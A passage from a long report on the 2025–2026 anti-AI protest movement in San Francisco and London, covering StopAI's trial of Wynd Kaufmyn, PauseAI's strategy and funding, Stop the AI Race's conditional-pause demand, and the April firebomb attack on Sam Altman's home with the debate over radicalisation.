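Others blamed the movement's language, as Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric* does in its title. That claim is hard to judge from a single case, especially when nobody knows what the man intended and the fellow activists who warned the police shared his fear of extinction. But StopAI's tone reflected badly on it. It ended its statement with "We will NEVER pause. We WILL win", which one commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum called "really inappropriate" when hundreds of people had reason to fear for their safety.

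Reichstadter went back to OpenAI on 4 December, and police arrested him for allegedly defying a judge's order to stay away. StopAI has since said it removed both founders in 2025, but Reichstadter spoke at its press conference before the blockade trial in 2026, and Gazetteer SF described him as still affiliated.

### The trial of Wynd Kaufmyn

Wynd Kaufmyn was the first StopAI member to stand trial in San Francisco. She is 68 and taught computer science at the city's community college for more than 40 years. She had sat in front of the chained doors on 22 February 2025. Her lawyer planned to argue necessity, a defence that excuses a crime if the defendant committed it to prevent a greater harm.

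Reichstadter had claimed the same right at the doors, speaking of an "imminent threat to our lives". Kaufmyn said she believed there was a credible risk of human extinction within one to three years. A jury that agreed with her about the danger might still have rejected the defence, because California courts also ask whether the defendant had an adequate lawful alternative, and PauseAI US was pursuing one in the same city. Locking a closed office for part of a Saturday also seems unlikely to have prevented extinction.

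Stuart Russell, the Berkeley AI researcher who had signed the 2023 pause letter, testified as an expert witness. In June 2026 the jury nevertheless convicted Kaufmyn on all four counts: trespassing, interfering with a business, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse at a riot. The judge then dismissed the business interference charge, citing what her lawyer called "first amendment issues", according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*. Kaufmyn said the verdict made her "disappointed in humans".

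She had faced up to a year in jail. The judge sentenced her to 14 days, of which she would serve seven, and ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters and to pay fines and fees, which she could work off with 128 hours of community service. In August she spoke from the county jail to Democracy Now!, which introduced her as probably the first person jailed for protesting against the development of AI. Reichstadter had been held in the same jail in December, though she may have been the first to receive a sentence for such a protest.

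The sentence was light, and the trial brought a leading AI researcher before a jury, but it drew only modest publicity. Gazetteer SF was the only news outlet that came to StopAI's press conference on the morning the case opened, and about 20 of the group's members attended.

### The case for small, lawful protests

PauseAI hopes its protests will build the public support that a sympathetic member of the European Parliament said she needed. Da Rui and Fournes explain in their 2026 appeal for funds, *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, why agreement alone does not make such a politician act. She would have to fight an industry her own government is courting, and none of her constituents has raised the subject. Da Rui and Fournes draw on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who held that politicians take notice of a movement because of its worthiness,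 unity, numbers and commitment.

PauseAI's San Francisco protests had poor turnout. If politicians judge public concern by turnout, a dozen people outside OpenAI may persuade them that hardly anyone cares. PauseAI replies that even small protests get good coverage because the subject is fairly new, and the February 2024 protest is an example. But novelty fades, and an article about a dozen protesters alerts a politician to a possible danger without showing that voters will punish her for ignoring it.

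Growth could in turn weaken unity. A PauseAI volunteer in Australia, commenting on da Rui and Fournes's appeal, estimated that about half of the people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other grievances about AI. PauseAI welcomes them as long as they want the same pause. That is sensible for a group that needs more members, but it leaves politicians less sure what would satisfy its members.

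Da Rui and Fournes defend small protests more convincingly, as preparation for large ones. They expect some shocking event to bring crowds suddenly into the movement, and think only an existing organisation could turn that support into policy. They cite Doug McAdam's study of Freedom Summer, the 1964 campaign to register black voters in Mississippi. All the applicants believed in the cause, and those who went differed from those who withdrew mainly in having ties to other participants and experience of organising. This makes it less damning that one San Francisco protester in October 2023 already knew most of the others, though a movement that starts among friends still has to recruit other people.

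*Go Mobilize*, an essay on what AI campaigners can learn from protests against genetically modified crops in Europe, offers some support for patience. Scientists first spliced genes into bacteria in 1973, and for more than two decades neither the public nor politicians cared much. The protesters later succeeded, but some of them tore up trial crops, so their success is not evidence that protesters should obey the law.

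There is little direct evidence of results. PauseAI US counts 194 meetings with lawmakers and more than 5,000 calls and emails from supporters, but these figures measure effort. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*, an attendee's account of a PauseAI US training and lobbying event, describes the meetings with congressional staff as going fairly well but hard to evaluate. PauseAI Global could not track participation in its campaigns until it adopted a new emailing tool in 2026.

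The most concrete result that da Rui and Fournes report came from a letter that PauseAI's British chapter wrote to the head of Google DeepMind, which 60 policymakers signed. The resulting article in TIME established that the company had not given Britain's AI Security Institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before release. A couple of months after the letter, the institute got early access to Gemini 3 Pro. The letter may have helped, but the timing alone cannot prove it.

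Da Rui and Fournes also concede that countries restricted human cloning, one of PauseAI's precedents for a treaty, without strong demand from voters. They argue that AI is different because companies and governments have much more to gain by continuing to develop it.

None of this explains why protesters should never break the law. In its guide for organisers, PauseAI says there is no evidence that protests backfire "unless the protest is violent". By that reasoning, StopAI's blockades were unlikely to backfire, because they were not violent. The rule makes more sense given the kind of group PauseAI wants to be. Da Rui and Fournes distinguish "rebels", who force an issue onto the agenda through defiance, from "change agents", who organise ordinary citizens, and they count PauseAI as a change agent. PauseAI asks cautious politicians to be seen with it, so an arrest would do it more harm than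 it would do StopAI.

They nonetheless believe a movement needs both. Radical activists can stretch the Overton window, so that a pause looks moderate beside a permanent ban. The two groups need not cooperate for this to happen, and PauseAI refuses to ally with anyone it expects to foster violence. But the public must be able to tell them apart, and their similar names make that harder. After the lockdown, PauseAI US had to explain that StopAI was a separate organisation. Da Rui and Fournes consider any association with violence potentially "catastrophic" for their movement, so a radical group could harm PauseAI more than it helps.

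StopAI's strongest argument is about time. PauseAI hopes to reach critical mass in two to three years, which may be too late if Kaufmyn is right about the danger. But blocking doors saves time only if it makes someone who can stop the companies act sooner. By the summer of 2026, Kaufmyn was taking StopAI's demonstrations to City Hall because, she said, the legislators there are "the ones that need to stop those companies".

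## 2026: larger marches past the labs and the attack on Sam Altman's home

OpenAI's military work, which PauseAI US had protested outside the company's office in February 2024, became a much bigger issue two years later. At the end of February 2026, OpenAI signed a contract that let the Pentagon use its models on classified systems. Anthropic had just refused to change its own Pentagon contract. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the new terms could allow mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label it had previously used only for foreign adversaries.

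OpenAI said its contract ruled out both uses, and on Monday 2 March it announced an amendment with further safeguards. The next evening, a crowd picketed its San Francisco headquarters. One protester told Local News Matters (2026) that nothing she had seen of the deal convinced her OpenAI's limits were as strict as Anthropic's. Holly Elmore had complained in 2024 that OpenAI could rewrite its usage policy whenever it liked. A contract is harder to rewrite because the other party has to agree, but this customer had just pressed Anthropic for fewer limits.

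About three dozen people came, according to Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine*. The organisers belonged to QuitGPT, a campaign to boycott ChatGPT, and neither account mentions PauseAI. Most of the protesters Platformer's reporter met used AI regularly. Many had recently left ChatGPT, and several were already loyal to Anthropic's Claude. Such a boycott does little to bring about a pause, since a subscriber who switches from ChatGPT to Claude moves their money from one frontier lab to another. Anthropic was also not clearly opposed to military AI. American forces were using Claude in operations in Iran, and Amodei's stated objection to autonomous weapons was that Claude was not yet reliable enough to run them.

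David Krueger, an AI researcher who has also supported StopAI, told the crowd that AI "will kill everybody". He hoped to build a "broad anti-AI coalition". Others had come to protest about jobs, billionaires, data centres or the Trump administration, and Platformer's reporter came away unsure whether the protesters had much in common beyond disliking OpenAI.

### PauseAI's march in London

PauseAI held its own big protest that winter in London, on 28 February. Its British chapter marched past the offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google with Pull the Plug, a new group that wants citizens' assemblies to decide how AI develops. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reported a peak crowd of about 300. Pull the Plug counted 500 over the day, including a discussion meeting after the march. A PauseAI protest in London the previous summer had drawn only a few dozen people.

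The marchers' complaints were as varied as those of the crowd at OpenAI. Three picture-book authors and illustrators objected to AI companies copying their work, and other marchers worried about data centres' water use. Maxime Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive, told the crowd that people with different concerns had "all arrived at the same conclusion: slow down". In its press release, PauseAI (2026) made a narrower demand, calling on the chief executives of the leading AI companies to publicly support a pause as a first step towards binding international regulation.

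### The conditional pause

Three weeks later a new group, Stop the AI Race, brought a similar demand to San Francisco. Its leader, Michaël Trazzi, hosts The Inside View, the podcast on which Elmore had been interviewed about pausing AI. On Saturday 21 March the group marched from Anthropic's headquarters to the offices of OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI* (Campbell, 2026) reported dozens of people at Anthropic, the first stop. PauseAI members joined the march, as did StopAI according to Goldman, but neither group organised it.

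Stop the AI Race wants the head of every major lab to publicly promise to pause frontier model development "if every other major lab in the world credibly does the same". In October 2023, PauseAI had asked companies to say they would support a pause in principle. Stop the AI Race's demand goes further because it would commit each company to pausing once the condition was met.

The demand is meant to get around the labs' usual excuse, that a company which stops alone hands the lead to its rivals. A lab that makes the promise can carry on until every rival has made it too, and then all of them have to stop. Trazzi told Campbell he thought that once everyone had agreed to the conditional pause, "we can enforce this pausing of AI."

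That last step would be hard. "Does the same" could mean that the other labs have promised to pause, or that they have paused. If it means they have paused, all five could promise in good faith and then wait for one another to stop first. The labs would need to agree on a date to stop and find a way to check one another, because a lab that kept training in secret would gain more from a pause than from an open race.

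Under PauseAI's proposed treaty, government inspectors and sanctions would deal with these problems. The treaty would also bind companies founded later, which the labs' promises would not. PauseAI also tries to settle what counts as a frontier model and when the pause would end, which Stop the AI Race leaves open in its one-sentence demand.

A chief executive can agree to the conditional pause quickly, which made it attractive in March 2026, when the American government seemed unlikely to pursue a treaty. The White House had published a plan for national AI legislation just before the march, and President Trump was encouraging Congress to limit AI companies' liability. But if any major lab refused to pause, whether in San Francisco or in China, all the others would be released from their commitments, and Stop the AI Race has no way to penalize a lab that refuses.

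### The march of 11 July

Stop the AI Race marched again on Saturday 11 July, from OpenAI to Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Hunter (2026) reported a turnout of hundreds in *Hundreds protest OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google in San Francisco*, and the writer Robin Sloan, who took part, estimated the "low hundreds". Either figure would make the march several times the size of any PauseAI protest recorded in the city. Hunter photographed a giant orange banner reading "PAUSE AI" beneath OpenAI's offices. The banner does not show that PauseAI had an official part in the march, because the group's name is also a fair summary of what everyone there wanted.

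In *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, Sloan (2026) says he joined because the march had a narrow demand that the companies could conceivably meet. He did not want to outlaw language models and would have stayed away from a march against AI in general. PauseAI also prefers one clear demand, but its treaty takes much longer to explain.

### The attack of 10 April

At about 4 a.m. on 10 April, between the two marches, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco and set an outer gate on fire. Less than an hour later, a man tried to smash the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and threatened to burn the building down. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Spring, Texas, and prosecutors accuse him of both acts. According to court papers described in Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman*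 (2026), he wrote about AI's danger to humanity and "our impending extinction". Prosecutors say he was carrying a list of AI executives' names and addresses.

Reporters soon found that he had used PauseAI's public server on Discord, a chat service. In a message on 3 December 2025, he wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." Some commentators called him a PauseAI activist.

PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) condemned the attack and denied that the suspect was a member of the group. He had joined its server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages there. None explicitly called for violence, although moderators had judged one ambiguous and warned him. PauseAI said he had held no role, attended no events and joined no campaigns. After the attack, the group banned him and a moderator began deleting his messages, which PauseAI described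 as its normal practice after a ban. The moderator stopped when colleagues realised that investigators might need them.

Elmore told Goldman that the server belonged to the international group and that PauseAI US organises through separate channels. She was travelling to Washington for a demonstration on Capitol Hill when the attack happened. She felt that people were smearing her group by connecting it with the suspect.

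According to StopAI, he had also introduced himself on its public forum several months before the attack and asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" Someone told him firmly that it would, and he never posted there again.

### Whether talk of extinction radicalises people

Critics had already blamed the movement's language after the November lockdown at OpenAI, and the attack on Altman's home made their argument harder to dismiss. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes the AI Panic newsletter, told Goldman that apocalyptic talk can radicalise young, anxious people in search of a purpose "even without explicit calls for violence". She pointed to a 2024 documentary in which Elmore urges activists to grasp how little time may be left. Weiss-Blatt accepted that Elmore never advocates violence, but she objected to "raising the stakes about doom" and asked how long the people who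 do it could avoid responsibility for the results.

Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, thought this conflated people who want to destroy technology by force with people who want regulation or a pause. He compared the campaigners with the Luddites, English textile workers of the early 1800s who, in his account, turned to violence after nobody listened to their complaints. He concluded that ignoring people who fear AI could make extremism more likely, and that it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of groups like PauseAI.

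PauseAI similarly said that the alternative to organised, peaceful movements is "isolated, desperate individuals acting alone". Valerie Sizemore, one of StopAI's leaders, said the group's nonviolent work mattered even more after the attack because it gave people "something other than violence to do".

The known facts about the suspect do not fit either side very well. Both groups discouraged him, which counts against the idea that activists encouraged him. But he also had access to a peaceful outlet for two years and hardly used it, so it did not work for him. It may have worked for others, though nobody can count attacks that did not happen. Weiss-Blatt's narrower claim, that fear of extinction can drive a vulnerable person to violence without anyone recommending it, is plausible. That claim would apply to others besides Elmore, since the heads of the labs also say that the risk of extinction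 is real, as Trazzi told Campbell.

His lawyer, Diamond Ward, says he was in acute psychosis at the time of the attack. According to Courthouse News, Ward told a judge that the defendant had started seeing a psychiatrist in February and had more than one diagnosis. If Ward is right, the movement's language may have influenced whom he attacked without being the main reason he became violent.

### The criminal case

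Newsday (2026) reported that Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty in state court on 5 May to attempted murder and attempted arson. He also faces federal charges of attempting to destroy property with explosives and possessing an unregistered firearm, a term that includes firebombs under federal law.

In June it emerged that police were looking for a possible accomplice. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that an unidentified young woman had phoned the suspect's hotel two days before the attack to ask for a late checkout. The call is weak evidence of a conspiracy, and no report of an arrest has been found.

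At a hearing on 8 July, the court heard that his diagnosis would allow him to seek diversion, in which a defendant receives treatment instead of going to trial. Ward said the defence was not pursuing this for now. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) gave 19 August as the date of the preliminary hearing, at which a judge decides whether there is enough evidence for a trial. No report of that hearing's outcome or of a verdict has been found.

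### Autumn: a surge of support, but not outside OpenAI

On 8 September, researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he was resigning from Anthropic. He had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI, and PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reported his view that neither company was developing AI responsibly. The news helped PauseAI more than any of its protests had. Within days, tens of thousands of people signed up to its British campaign, according to *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026). Joseph Miller, who runs PauseAI UK, recalled that only two people had come to its first protest, in 2023.

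PauseAI's leaders had said they were preparing for a sudden opportunity like this. In *Crunch Time is Now. Drop Everything*, Fournes urged everyone working on AI safety to spend the next few days doing nothing but contacting journalists and politicians, going to protests and speaking out. PauseAI wanted Trump to negotiate a pause treaty with Xi Jinping, and it wanted the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, to call a summit on such a treaty. On 15 September its British supporters demonstrated at the gates of Downing Street.

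There was little of this enthusiasm in San Francisco. Two days after the Downing Street protest, Stop the AI Race held a rally outside Dreamforce, the software company Salesforce's annual conference. Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, counted about two dozen people. The Thursday morning timing may have kept some people away, but the July march had drawn perhaps ten times as many.

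About two dozen people also came to OpenAI on Tuesday 20 October for a national walkout to "Freeze AI". KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) reported rallies in 50 American cities and on college campuses. Climate activists, civil rights leaders and union leaders had launched the organiser, Irreplaceable, in August. They wanted AI development to stop while the public and Congress set rules, so their freeze could begin with American law alone, unlike the treaty PauseAI proposes. An organiser from Stop the AI Race spoke at the San Francisco rally. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists that group among its partners, alongside National Nurses United and the Sunrise Movement, a climate group, but does not list PauseAI.

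Campaigners planned marches in six cities for 14 November to call for an AI treaty. A treaty was PauseAI's central demand, but a StopAI organiser called the San Francisco march, and it is unclear whether PauseAI took part. No count of the crowd has been found.

### What the labs said and did

The labs have said little to the protesters directly. OpenAI did not answer Platformer's questions about the March picket. It did amend its Pentagon contract, but it announced the change the day before the picket, amid a wider backlash in which thousands of people discussed online how to cancel ChatGPT.

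Anthropic has come closer to the marchers' position. In a post that Sloan quotes, the company's Anthropic Institute wrote that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. It promised to research systems that would let developers verify that others had stopped. If such systems existed, it wrote, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that other developers near the frontier verifiably did so too.

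Sloan saw the spirit of the conditional pause in this, and the two are similar. But "we expect" is a forecast, which the company could revise without breaking its word, and it depends on verification systems that nobody has built. Stop the AI Race wants Anthropic to promise a conditional pause before those systems exist. Anthropic has a reasonable case for putting verification first, since a pause that nobody can check would reward cheating. But that order also means the company need not stop until someone solves a hard technical and diplomatic problem.

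Trazzi thinks chief executives are listening. The best evidence came on 30 November, when Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Anthropic went beyond the conditional pause by not waiting for its rivals, but otherwise fell well short of it, because the delay was brief and smaller-scale research continued.

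None of the sources found links the delay to the protests. Amodei said that its purpose was to improve security and alignment, the work of making AI do what people intend, and that no particular incident had prompted it. By then he was also under pressure from people within the industry. Coxon had publicly resigned from Amodei's company, two months after the July appeal by employees of the leading AI companies. Compared with that pressure, a protest by two dozen people outside a competitor's office is unlikely to have been decisive, though the marches may have helped make a pause an ordinary thing to discuss.

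### PauseAI's money and its present work

PauseAI was short of money for most of the year. Da Rui and Fournes put its total spending since 2023 at under $600,000 and warned that its funds would run out in October 2026. The Future of Life Institute, its largest single funder, spent $17 million in 2024 alone, about 28 times PauseAI's three-year total. In a later comment, Fournes reported a donation that should last another two months, until about the end of the year. If the money ran out, PauseAI would go back to relying on volunteers.

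The shortage also affected the national groups, and PauseAI Global now expects them to raise their own money. Miller wrote that PauseAI UK cost about £100,000 a year and that PauseAI Global could pay for it only until the end of June.

The British group stayed open after both deadlines passed. On the weekend of 21 and 22 November, hundreds of people marched through London with PauseAI UK, according to Anadolu Agency's *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore*. No later accounts have been found, so it is unclear whether the September sign-ups brought in enough money to keep paid staff or whether volunteers now do more of the work.

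PauseAI US has focused much of its visible effort on Washington. The April demonstration on Capitol Hill was accompanied by meetings with members of Congress and was probably part of PauseCon. Elmore described this work to Goldman as "democratic change through democratic means". She lives in Berkeley, across the bay from OpenAI, but there is no known record of her group holding its own protest in San Francisco that autumn.
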